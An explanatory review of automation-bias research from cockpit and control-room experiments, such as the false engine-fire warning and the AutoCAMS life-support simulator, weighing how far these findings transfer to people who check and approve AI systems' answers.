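# Automation bias in cockpits and control rooms as a model for people overseeing AI

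## Automation bias and the person who checks an AI's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without adequate checking, or against other evidence. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying airline pilots, whose cockpits had come to contain many computers that monitored the engines, planned the route and issued warnings. The term now also appears in European Union law and in international assessments of AI safety, where it describes the tendency to accept an AI system's output too readily.

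In the classic case, which researchers have staged in flight simulators, a pilot sees a warning that an engine is on fire and shuts the engine down, even though its gauges contradict the warning. In the newer case, an overseer, meaning a person who must accept, reject or grade an AI's output, reads a wrong answer and an explanation for it. The explanation is a few fluent paragraphs of reasons, which may or may not reflect how the system produced the answer. The overseer approves the answer, even though a source document that would expose the mistake is one click away.

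Overseeing AI looks similar to monitoring automation in a cockpit or control room, and people who write rules for AI already treat the two as related. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups findings from aviation with evidence about AI users under one heading. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the Act's one-line definition simplifies decades of research.

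A fire warning also differs from an AI's answer because it comes without an argument. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), fluent explanations distinguish language models' advice from older automated advice and make it seem more credible. The mistakes differ too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and the general public, describes current AI errors as often plausible but false, rather than obvious breakdowns. It is therefore unclear whether the pilot's failure is a good model for the overseer's.

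### What the terms mean

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in 1996. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, quote their definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, people use an automated aid's alert, diagnosis or recommendation as an effort-saving rule of thumb, instead of searching for information and weighing it themselves.

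This definition describes how somebody decides and leaves open whether the decision is good. With a good aid it usually will be, as Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge. But in the cockpit study that followed in 1998, *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues applied the term to the errors that result from the shortcut. The difference matters when reading the experiments because researchers can simply count errors, but to detect the shortcut they have to find out what people looked at before they decided.

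The definition also doesn't require the adviser to be a machine or the one relying on it to be a person. Dzindolet and colleagues expected people to rely on a human adviser's decisions in the same way. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies the idea to a language model that audits software with an analysis tool, and examines whether the model relies too much on the tool's assurances.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, defines two kinds of error. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong automated directive or warning, either without verifying it or despite contrary indications. An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. Shutting down the healthy engine is a commission error. A pilot makes an omission error when the plane drifts from its planned altitude on autopilot, no alert sounds, and the pilot does nothing, although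 the altimeter plainly disagrees with the flight plan. An overseer makes the same error when an AI reviewing a contract lists three faulty clauses and the overseer doesn't read far enough to find the fourth.

Studies of AI mostly use the term over-reliance for accepting an AI's wrong answer, which is a commission error. The newer literature also tends to define automation bias itself as over-reliance. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), for example, defines it as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. This definition fits an overseer who approves a bad answer better than one who misses the fourth clause, because the AI made no recommendation about that clause.

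A complacent operator habitually checks an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, and can do so for years without an accident if the system doesn't fail. The term "complacency" comes from research on people who monitor automation, while "automation bias" comes from research on decision aids, which are systems that raise alerts, diagnose a situation or recommend an action to a person who decides. The two concepts overlap. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) argue that a person who accepts an aid's diagnosis without cross-checking it against evidence from another source is doing what a complacent monitor does.

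People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore an aid that is right. Aviation researchers call this disuse, and a more recent literature on the same tendency calls it algorithm aversion. Dzindolet and colleagues put the two failures in a form that lets an experimenter measure both:

- over-reliance is P(person errs | aid errs), the probability that the person is wrong given that the aid is wrong;
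- disuse is P(person errs | aid correct), the probability that the person is wrong given that the aid is right.

Anyone who proposes a remedy has to report both numbers, since teaching people to distrust everything easily lowers the first. The first number also needs a baseline, which is how often people make the same errors without the aid. If a task has only two possible answers, a person who errs when the aid errs will have given the same answer, even if the aid didn't influence them. The case might have been hard enough that they would have got it wrong alone.

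### Three proposed causes

Mosier and Skitka offered three hypotheses about why people use automation badly, and Dzindolet and colleagues built their framework on them.

The first explanation for automation bias is that people save effort. Psychologists speak of the "cognitive miser", who avoids thinking where a shortcut will do. Gathering and comparing readings takes work, and the aid has already produced a conclusion. In the extreme case, the person adopts it at once. In milder cases, the person does think but gives the aid's conclusion too much weight, for instance by not looking for alternatives to a route the computer has proposed.

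The second is that people credit the machine with authority. They believe it knows better. Dzindolet and colleagues refine this into a comparison: what counts is how reliable the aid seems relative to how reliable one seems to oneself. They expect errors on both sides of the comparison. People tend to overrate their own ability, which pushes them towards disuse. They also tend to expect near-perfect performance from machines they have not yet worked with, which pushes them towards over-reliance. (They call this expectation a "bias toward automation" and warn readers not to confuse it with automation bias, a warning the similarity of the names makes necessary.)

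The third is that people share responsibility with the machine. Members of a group often work less hard than they would alone, because each feels less responsible for the result. If a person and an aid form a team of two, the person may slacken in the same way. On this account, how hard the person works depends on whether their effort seems needed, whether the team's success will affect the outcome, and whether the outcome is worth the effort. Fatigue, boredom and many other tasks all make that effort more demanding.

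These causes reinforce one another. Someone who thinks the aid is superior will also think their own effort is unnecessary, and will then check fewer gauges. The resulting wrong decision does not by itself reveal which cause produced it, so researchers have disagreed about how much each cause matters. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) sort the literature into a "cognitive-heuristic" account, which attributes the bias to limits on attention and effort, and an "overtrust" account, which attributes it to believing in the machine more than its performance justifies. Skitka and Mosier came to favour the cognitive-heuristic account. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in an influential 2010 review, traced both complacency and automation bias to overtrust.

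Incentives can lead people to defer to a machine even when none of these causes is present and they have no mistaken view of it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment tools especially reliable, but preferred to use them because it lowered the professional risk of their decisions. An overseer whose employer punishes slow approvals also has an incentive to defer.

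### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues use the two accounts to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak kind, a person follows the aid without checking accessible evidence that contradicts it, like the pilot who never glances at the engine gauges. In the strong kind, the person has paid attention to that evidence and follows the aid anyway, like the pilot who reads the gauges, sees that they look normal and still shuts the engine down. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak kind as negligence and the strong kind as deference, by which they mean treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of its source.

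Manzey and colleagues had drawn much the same distinction in 2012, between incomplete cross-checking and active discounting. They added a third possibility, looking without seeing, in which the person opens the information that contradicts the aid but does not take it in. This case falls between weak and strong bias. A record of the person's eye movements or mouse clicks would resemble strong bias because it would show that they consulted the evidence, but they did not overrule that evidence because they never noticed the contradiction. This seems a very natural mistake for an overseer who scrolls through a source document while the AI's explanation is still fresh in mind.

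Both kinds of automation bias require contrary evidence within the person's reach. A pilot who follows a bad instruction when every instrument reading is consistent with it has made an error but has not shown bias. "Within reach" is harder to define, but Jovchevski and colleagues settle on evidence that a person with the right expertise for the role could recognise as contradictory with their best mental effort. Evidence that is technically available but would take unreasonable time or labour to use does not count, and an error made under an impossible workload may not be automation bias at all.

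Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, regardless of how confident the person is in their own judgment. They are replying to the objection that strong automation bias hardly exists, because it seems sensible for someone unsure of their own judgment to follow a system that has usually been right. In their example, a loan officer tentatively judges an applicant with irregular but legitimate income to be creditworthy, but an AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people who live on gig work, but still defers to it because of its good general record.

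The officer does seem biased, but the example is persuasive because the officer knows about this system's blind spot. If the officer knew only that the system was right more often than they were, deferring would be the better policy, even though it would sometimes produce a wrong decision. One mistaken acceptance is therefore poor evidence of bias. The paper partly concedes this point, accepting that deference can be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at tasks people cannot verify. This concession applies to many uses of AI. Researchers on scalable oversight look for methods that would let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves, and in such cases the overseer's own contrary opinion may be worth little.

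### What would have to be true

To use the cockpit as a model for AI oversight, one has to establish three separate claims.

Automation bias in the cockpit is a useful model for AI oversight only if the errors are alike. A pilot and a person checking an AI's answer can both accept a wrong output, but the pilot also has gauges to check it against. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, describes much of the modern pilot's job as a search for coherence, which means checking that the indicators agree with one another and with the state the aircraft should be in. Because cockpit instruments are so reliable, a coherent picture is normally an accurate one. An AI's answer and its explanation can also agree perfectly, but because they come from the same system, their agreement gives far less assurance than agreement between a warning and a separate gauge. An overseer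 who checks only whether the reasoning supports the answer is relying on coherence that the AI can easily produce even when the answer is wrong. The parallel with the pilot is close where the overseer has an independent source to consult, and it weakens as that source becomes harder to reach or understand.

The causes must also be alike. Someone checking an AI's answer at a desk could be saving effort, crediting the AI with authority or sharing responsibility. But they might also read the AI's explanation carefully and find it convincing, without having an exaggerated view of AI. The three original hypotheses don't describe this case very well, because they were developed for devices such as warning lights, which don't give arguments.

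Finally, the remedies must transfer to people overseeing AI. This claim is partly independent of the other two. A second source of evidence might catch a wrong answer regardless of why the person accepted it. A prompt to verify could help someone who forgot to check, but might do little for someone who checked and was persuaded, or who has nothing to check against.

In a simulator study, the experimenter plants the failure, so the right response is known, and can often record which readings a participant opened. The experimenter can also run the same events with and without the aid. Skitka explains that this comparison is needed because people also miss things in ordinary manual work, so it alone shows whether the aid made them miss more. She notes that commission errors have no equivalent baseline, since a person without an aid has no directive to follow. Researchers can still count how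 often unaided people choose the same wrong action, and that is the comparison to look for with AI answers. A simulator cannot reproduce a real engine or the effect of years of uneventful work.

Accident reports and operating records come from real work with real consequences, but they seldom include a comparable group who did the same job without the aid. They may also lack a known right answer to judge decisions against. Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to make the AI Act's provision hard to enforce, because for many decisions it will be difficult or impossible to tell what an unbiased overseer would have concluded.

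Formal models can be used to work out what a person ought to do, given the aid's accuracy, the effort of checking and the harm a mistake would cause. They can also show that a plausible assumption is wrong. In 1985 Robert Sorkin and David Woods analysed an alarm and its human monitor with signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. An alarm with a lower threshold catches more real faults but also raises more false alarms. They found that the threshold that gave the best performance for the alarm alone did not give the best performance for the alarm and the person together. A model of this kind cannot show how a tired pilot or a hurried overseer will behave, but it provides a standard for judging whether someone checks too little. Without that standard, it is impossible to tell whether a low rate of checking is complacency or good sense.

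## Flight simulation experiments: how often people follow wrong advice

The clearest early flight simulation experiment on automation bias used students instead of pilots, and half of the students did the whole task without an aid.

### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

For a NASA-funded project, Skitka and colleagues tested 80 undergraduates, one at a time, on a simplified flight task. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft on a moving target, which needed constant attention. Meanwhile, they had to press a coloured button each time the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watch a set of gauges. If one gauge entered a red zone, they had to press the button for that gauge. If three did at once, they had to press a reset button. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds in the red, so a student looking elsewhere could miss the event. Each student faced 100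 such events over eight flights of a little more than eight minutes each.

Half the students also had an aid, which announced events in a corner of the screen and recommended a response. It handled 88 of the events correctly. It failed to announce six, each an opportunity for an omission error, and gave a wrong directive on another six, each an opportunity for a commission error. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. Every student in this group still remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate.

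| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events with correct prompts | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Misses among the 6 unannounced events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | no directives |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong directives. At one point, Skitka's report gives the aided students a "65% accuracy rate" on the unannounced events, but a mean of 2.44 misses out of six is an accuracy rate of 59%. The 65% seems to have been copied from the result for wrong directives. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a magazine account of the published version of the experiment, gives the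 figures correctly.

The 3% miss rate makes the unaided students look more vigilant than they were. On the unannounced events, Skitka counted any button press as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button. On the 88 ordinary events, where only the right button counted, the unaided students scored 82%. But the lenient rule applied to both groups, so it cannot explain why the aided students missed so many more of the unannounced events.

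Despite these errors, the students with the aid did better overall. Compared with students who worked alone, they got about eleven more events right out of the 88 with correct prompts, and about six fewer right out of the twelve where the aid failed. The two measures from Dzindolet and colleagues, introduced above, show the same trade-off. When the aid was right, students who had it erred on 6% of events, compared with 18% for students who worked alone. When it was wrong or silent, they erred on 53%. If all errors are equally serious and students keep the same habits, an aid like this one would have to fail on about one event in five before students did better without it.

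A student who copied the aid on every event would have scored 88, almost exactly the aided students' average. The aided students caught nearly half of the aid's twelve failures, but they made mistakes on about five of the events where it was right, which cancelled the gain. The aid made the students more accurate, but together they were no more accurate than the aid alone, even though the students had perfectly reliable gauges on the same screen. That is discouraging for anyone who adds a human overseer to a system to catch its errors.

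Students varied widely around these averages. Of the 39 in the analysis, nine followed all six wrong directives and about a quarter followed two or fewer, including one who followed none.

On average, students underestimated the aid, so too high an opinion of it does not readily explain their errors. The aid announced 94% of events, but students guessed 81%. They also guessed that about 82% of its directives were right, when the true figure was about 94%. Someone who believes that one source is right 82% of the time and another is always right has no reason to prefer the first when they conflict.

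The questionnaires suggest that students' expectations of the aid mattered. Students who said that it helped them respond accurately, or that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map, made more errors of both kinds. For commission errors, these correlations were around 0.6, which is high for a questionnaire. They fit the idea that people share responsibility with a machine. However, students answered after the flights, so an hour of relying on the aid might well have shaped how they described it.

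Skitka may have misread one negative correlation with errors. The table in the report labels the measure as the share of events on which students thought the aid had failed. If that label is correct, students who expected more failures made fewer errors, which is consistent with the other results. Skitka instead concludes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the overall picture contradictory.

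The aid did not free up attention for flying either. Even if students with the aid saved effort by not watching the gauges, they tracked the target with the joystick no better than the others. They also rated the task just as difficult and their own effort just as high.

Undergraduates earning course credit had little reason to care about a simulated task, which may have made them careless. But they also saw the aid fail about once every five or six minutes, which should have kept them more alert than a pilot, who may fly for years without seeing a particular warning system fail. The first difference may have raised the error rates and the second should have lowered them, so 41% and 65% are poor estimates of what would happen in a real cockpit. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable, because both were equally young and inexperienced, and neither was in danger.

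### Pilots and the false fire warning

In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, professional pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The part-task simulator reproduced only some of a pilot's instruments and duties. When automated functions failed without an alert, the pilots' rate of omission errors reached 55%. The researchers also planted a false message that an engine was on fire, and every pilot shut the engine down.

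According to Aviation Today, the researchers had reminded the pilots during preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. The pilots still shut down the engine because of the message alone. In a questionnaire after the flight, an hour or so later, they answered that the message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running without further signs.

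A pilot might reasonably shut down the engine first and investigate later, because an engine fire can destroy an aircraft, whereas an airliner can usually land safely with one engine shut down. On the questionnaire, however, the pilots judged the shutdown to be the riskier choice. Still, people often state a stricter rule in a questionnaire than they would think wise with an alarm sounding. Every pilot followed the false warning, but it was a single, unusually urgent event, so it does not imply that pilots would follow every wrong instruction, such as a bad suggestion for saving fuel.

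The 55% is harder to interpret because the study had no group of pilots who flew the same events without automation. The student experiment did include a group without automation, but it used a different task and much less skilled participants. Together, the two studies make it likely that automation caused a good part of the pilots' misses, but they don't show how large a part. They also give no reason to think that professional experience prevents the problem.

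When the pilots explained their decision to shut down the engine, 67% of them recalled at least one supporting sign of fire that had not been there. Mosier calls this "phantom memory" and reports that it appeared again in a later study of crews. Experience may have contributed to these false memories. Mosier's explanation is that an experienced pilot knows which readings go together and can come to see the expected pattern instead of the one on the panel. A novice who doesn't know which readings indicate a fire would have less basis for imagining them.

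The study does not establish when the false memories formed. Pilots may have glanced at the engine display during the flight, expected signs of fire and thought they saw them, which would be an extreme case of looking without seeing. Or they may not have looked, and later assumed the signs had been there because shutting down the engine would otherwise have made no sense. Either way, people's reports of what they checked are weak evidence that they checked it. An employer who asks overseers to confirm that they compared an AI's answer with its sources would face the same problem, even if every overseer answered honestly.

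Pilots sometimes investigate conflicting information instead of ignoring it. In a 2007 experiment that Mosier summarises, pilots who found indicators that disagreed took longer to diagnose the problem, opened more information and double-checked more of it. When the researchers pressed them for a quick diagnosis, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made more mistakes. Time pressure was most harmful when the indicators conflicted, which is when a thorough search is most useful.

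### Wrong advice about ice

In the fire study, following the aid's wrong advice meant taking an unnecessary precaution, but in an icing study it could mean losing control of the aircraft. Ice on either the wings or the tail can make an aircraft stall, but the two kinds of stall require nearly opposite recoveries, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis can make things worse than if they had done nothing.

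In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which described the icing problem, and nine had a command display, which showed how to respond. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

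Pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of cases. Correct advice lowered that to 18%, and wrong advice raised it to 89%.

The unaided pilots avoided a stall in most cases, so the simulator must have given them enough information to manage without advice. The wrong advice therefore seems to have caused most of the stalls that followed it. The figures do not show whether the pilots who stalled after wrong advice overlooked the information in the simulator or noticed it and trusted the aid more.

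Correct advice prevented far fewer stalls than wrong advice caused. On these figures, an aid that gave wrong advice more than about one time in six would produce more stalls than no aid. This estimate is rough because it treats the cases as interchangeable and assumes that pilots would keep trusting an aid that failed so often. It is close to the one-in-five figure from the student experiment, where an error meant an unpressed button rather than a stalled aircraft near the ground.

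Sarter and Schroeder also found that wrong information did more damage on the command display than on the status display. McGuirl and Sarter did not find this difference when they used the icing task again in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), a study of displays that show a system's confidence. The difference, if it holds, would favor displays that describe the problem and let the person choose the response, because someone who has to work out the response might notice that the description doesn't fit.

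With nine pilots in each group, a few individuals could have produced the original difference. There is also reason to expect little difference in this task, because a trained pilot who believes the ice is on the tail already knows how to respond. A wrong diagnosis therefore leads to the wrong recovery almost as surely as a wrong command does. A status display might help more when a diagnosis leaves several responses open. For now, it would be a mistake to assume that an AI that only describes a situation is safer to rely on than one that recommends an action.

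There is better evidence that the kind of error an aid usually makes affects how people respond to it. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 people a simulated drone task with an imperfect collision warning. One version tended to miss real dangers and another tended to raise false alarms. People acted on warnings more often when the system was prone to misses, and were more willing to carry on without a warning when it was prone to false alarms. Both versions lowered trust by a similar amount. People seem to learn which kind of mistake a system makes, and adjust their response either to warnings or to the absence of warnings, but not both.

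*Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a review for NASA by Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), describes earlier experiments in which people supervised simulated drones. Those whose automated aid often missed failures watched the gauges more closely and neglected their other tasks. They also responded faster to the aid's alarms, which suggests that they weren't verifying them. Learning to look for what an aid misses can therefore leave people more vulnerable to its false alarms. Similarly, an overseer who has learned that an AI overlooks problems in contracts might read the whole contract carefully but accept every problem the AI reports without checking it.

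Few of the aids in these simulators gave reasons for their advice. An exception in the same review is a planner that suggested airports for emergency landings. Pilots trusted it most when it showed the logic behind its suggestion and least when it showed none. In another study, a rationale increased pilots' trust in a cockpit aid only when the aid's information was poor, and it did not improve their decisions. These results show that giving reasons could increase trust in automated advice before language models existed, and that it can do so even when the information is poor. They do not show that pilots accepted more wrong advice because it came with reasons.

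### Whether people fail to look

The remedy for commission errors depends on whether the bias behind them is weak or strong. Designers can put contrary evidence in front of people who don't look for it, but this will not help much if people see the evidence and discount it.

Skitka and colleagues tried to separate the two with written emergencies. They asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine airliner. There is a bang, a smell of smoke, and the aircraft becomes hard to handle. The flight computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Before going on, the students had to answer questions showing that they understood what each source indicated.

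The students then made 18 choices about which engine to turn off. The computer and the gauges were each right 90%, 80% or 50% of the time, in every combination, and the nearest airport was either close or far. Each choice scored +1 if it favoured the computer and −1 if it favoured the gauges. Because the design treated both sources equally, a student who cared only about reliability and broke ties at random would average about zero.

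The average across all students was 0.01, and they showed no overall preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

The average could be zero even if some students were biased towards the computer and others towards the gauges. Individual scores did cluster at −0.33 and +0.33, and Skitka takes this as a sign that some people systematically prefer one source. But the preference may have been harmless. In six of the 18 choices, the two sources were equally reliable. A student who chose the more reliable source in the other twelve would score exactly +0.33 by choosing the computer in all six ties, or −0.33 by choosing the gauges in all six. The clusters are therefore what one would expect from people who used the reliability figures correctly and favoured one source when the two were equally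 reliable.

Two more scenarios, with a car and a nuclear power plant, also produced averages close to zero. Unlike in the airliner scenario, only one source indicated a need to act, while the other implied that everything was fine. Students preferred to act, whichever source indicated the need. The 61 students who completed the nuclear scenario leaned towards the computer when it recommended shutting down the reactor (an average of 0.36) and towards the gauges when they indicated a shutdown (−0.38). They leaned more strongly towards shutting down when an overheating reactor could endanger the public. The 69 students in the car scenario preferred to pull over if the neighbourhood was safe, but not if it was dangerous.

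This preference for action complicates the simulator results. The false fire message was a reason to shut down, while the normal gauges gave no reason to act, so some of the apparent deference to the computer could be a preference for doing something about a possible fire. The same preference could partly explain why students followed wrong directives to press a button when no gauge reading required it. It doesn't explain why they followed directives to press the wrong button during a real event, since the gauge readings also required action, or why people made omission errors, which are failures to act.

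Skitka concludes that people make commission errors mainly because they stop looking too early, not because they dismiss what they find. Students in the simulator followed 65% of the wrong directives even though they knew that the gauges were perfect, whereas students given a written scenario usually followed the gauges when the figures favoured them. Knowing which source was better was evidently not enough in the simulator, where students also had to notice within a few seconds, while steering, that the two sources disagreed.

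Mosier and colleagues suggest that people might miss a less conspicuous gauge that contradicts an alert because the alert captures their attention. Designers make alerts bright, central or loud so that people will notice them, but a conspicuous alert can distract people from other necessary information and cut short their assessment of the situation.

The written scenarios support this account only indirectly, because they changed too many things at once. They showed both sources, but they also removed the joystick, the time limit and the other tasks, and they reduced an unfamiliar judgment to a comparison of two percentages. Any of these changes could have made the bias disappear. A student who calmly chooses 90% over 50% on paper might still discount a gauge when an alarm is flashing. People overseeing AI also rarely have a reliable percentage for the AI's answer, let alone for the source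 that contradicts it.

*Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* reports a later air-traffic experiment in which 24 people each judged 2,400 times whether aircraft would come too close to one another, sometimes alone and sometimes with an aid that was 90% reliable. The researchers fitted a mathematical model in which a person gathers evidence for each answer until one reaches a threshold. Their results suggested that advice slows the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer. People in this model still have to take in information from the display before they decide, so advice can influence a decision without replacing it. A simple division between looking and not looking at the display therefore seems too crude.

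The evidence in that task was also what people had to judge. It is much easier to skip a gauge off to one side that is used only to check an aid. The student experiment recorded which buttons people pressed but not where they looked, so we can't tell whether a student never looked at the gauge or looked but failed to take it in.

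## Process-control experiments: whether operators checked before they erred

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology got closer to an answer with their simulator, AutoCAMS, which hides each reading until someone clicks on it. It logs every click, so the researchers know which readings a person opened before accepting the automated aid's diagnosis.

### A life-support plant with hidden readings

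AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a space capsule. Its five subsystems normally keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits on their own. The operator supervises them and deals with faults, such as a blocked valve, a leak or a broken sensor. The task is meant to make much the same mental demands as a real control room, where operators have to work out from a few numbers what has gone wrong inside equipment they can't see.

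When a fault occurs, a red alarm appears and a clock starts. The aid displays its diagnosis next to the alarm. Suppose it names a fault that would leave the nitrogen flow at its standard level. To check this, the operator clicks on the nitrogen flow meter, which shows its value for ten seconds and then goes blank. If the flow is far below standard, the diagnosis is wrong, and the operator has to open other flow rates, tank levels or history graphs until the readings fit a different fault. The operator then chooses a repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which they have to keep the affected subsystem steady by hand. The alarm turns green if the order was right; otherwise it stays red, and the operator continues manual control until a correct repair is finished.

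Meanwhile, the operator also has to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute, supposedly to confirm the radio link. Accepting the aid's diagnosis immediately saves a good deal of work, but accepting a wrong one adds a minute or more of manual control.

A log of clicks does not by itself reveal whether somebody checked enough. For that, the researchers worked out which steps an operator needs to take to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. The easiest diagnoses need two readings and the middling ones three or four. The hardest need two readings and two interventions, in which the operator changes a setting and watches how the system responds, because the readings alone fit two different faults. A person's checking score is then

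checking score = necessary steps taken ÷ necessary steps,

counting only what they did between the alarm and the first repair order. A score of 1 means that they did everything needed.

This is a better measure of complacency than a count of glances, because an operator who opens only two readings may have checked all that an easy fault requires. However, a click doesn't show whether the operator took in the reading.

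### The first wrong diagnosis

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues spent a day teaching 56 engineering students to diagnose faults without help, and all the students passed a test on the procedures. On the second day, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. One group of 14 never had an aid, and the other three groups each had a different one for the middle three blocks. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed recommended actions, and the third also carried out those actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters told the students with aids that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

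The aid was right 18 times in a row, then misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block.

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis: 6 of the 14 whose aid only diagnosed (43%), 7 of the 14 whose aid recommended actions (50%) and 5 of the 14 whose aid acted (36%). Chance could easily produce these differences in groups this small, so they don't support Sarter and Schroeder's finding that a command does more damage than a description.

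In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. Skitka's flight experiment had no such baseline for commission errors. The fault was evidently not hard for students with this training, so most of those who misdiagnosed it with an aid would probably have got it right without one.

The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those working alone. On these figures, students with the same habits would do better without the aid only if it were wrong more than about one time in five, a threshold similar to the one in the student flight experiment.

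The log shows that 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it, so a failure to check could explain only seven of the errors. Overall, the 18 had not checked significantly less than the students who rejected the diagnosis.

The two groups did differ in how long they spent on each reading. While the aid was right, both groups worked at about the same pace. When it was wrong, the students who caught the mistake slowed down sharply, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues infer that the students who missed it were still following the routine they had learned but had stopped paying attention to what the readings showed. They consider misunderstanding unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. They also doubt that these students noticed the contradiction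 and overruled it, since that should have taken extra time.

The difference in pace is weaker evidence than it looks, because students who noticed the contradiction still had to work out what was really wrong before ordering a repair, and this alone would have slowed them down. So the difference doesn't show that people would notice more if a designer made them linger over each reading. Someone who kept a steady pace could also have seen an odd number and dismissed it within a second. Manzey and colleagues accepted that the data were not conclusive, and in their next experiment they asked the students what they had seen.

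### What the students could report

The second experiment used the most automated aid and 88 new students. For half of them, the session began with a wrong diagnosis. The aid was then right either five or 20 times before it gave the wrong diagnosis under study. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected this diagnosis. The student then had to state which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings related to one another.

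With the log and these answers, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, the first report of this experiment, could assign each commission error to one of three routes, which match the three kinds of bias that Manzey and colleagues distinguish:

- **not looking**: the student did not open all the readings needed to check the diagnosis;
- **looking without seeing**: the student opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed;
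- **discounting**: the student opened them all, correctly reported the contradiction and had followed the aid anyway.

Eleven students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not checked all the readings they needed. Another four had checked them without taking in what they showed. Three of these four reported that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level when it had been much lower, and the fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings he had opened. Only the remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, and he could not give a clear reason for following the aid.

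Not looking is the easiest of these routes to error to establish, because a student cannot have used a number that never appeared on the screen. But we can't conclude from the log that the missing reading would have kept the six students from erring. Some might have opened it and still failed to take it in, as four other students did.

The case for looking without seeing depends on comparing students who erred after a complete check with those who rejected the diagnosis. Four of the five who erred misreported what they had seen, while only four of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis could not recall everything they had checked. Even with so few people, a gap this wide is very unlikely to be chance. Some of it was to be expected, though, because a reading that surprises people and changes their decision is easier to remember than one that seems to confirm what they already thought. A fairer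 comparison would be with students who had just accepted a correct diagnosis, but the researchers never stopped the simulation at that point to ask what they had seen. People who check routinely may retain very little even when nothing is wrong. If so, the four students who erred and misreported their checks were checking as they usually did, in a way that could not have caught a mistake.

The three false reports about the nitrogen flow are more telling than ordinary forgetting, because the aid's diagnosis implied a standard flow. The students may have expected a normal value and so believed they had seen one. Or they may have remembered nothing and inferred the value from the diagnosis they had just accepted. The same uncertainty applies to the pilots' false memories in the engine-fire study, although the students answered immediately rather than after a flight. Either way, a number that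 should have changed the students' minds was on their screens and did not affect their decision.

Only one student, one case in 11, provides evidence of discounting. That is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 41%, which is too little evidence to conclude that people rarely overrule evidence they have understood. AutoCAMS also gave the students little reason to overrule it, because the contradiction was clear, they had learned what each reading meant, and the aid offered no argument for its diagnosis. Strong automation bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues use the term, should be more common where the contrary evidence is open to interpretation or the aid gives reasons for setting it aside.

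Students did not err more often after a longer run of the aid's correct diagnoses, although the researchers had expected them to. Six of 44 students erred after five correct diagnoses, and five of 44 erred after 20. Whether students had ever seen the aid get a diagnosis wrong seemed to matter more, since nine of the 11 who erred had not.

### Different error rates in the same simulator

An earlier experiment with AutoCAMS produced far more errors. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, analysed data from 23 students who had also learned to diagnose faults by hand and been warned that the aid could fail. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis near the end of the session, 74% followed it. (Manzey and colleagues later gave the figure as 75%.) In another experiment the same laboratory published in 2008, only 21% followed the wrong diagnosis.

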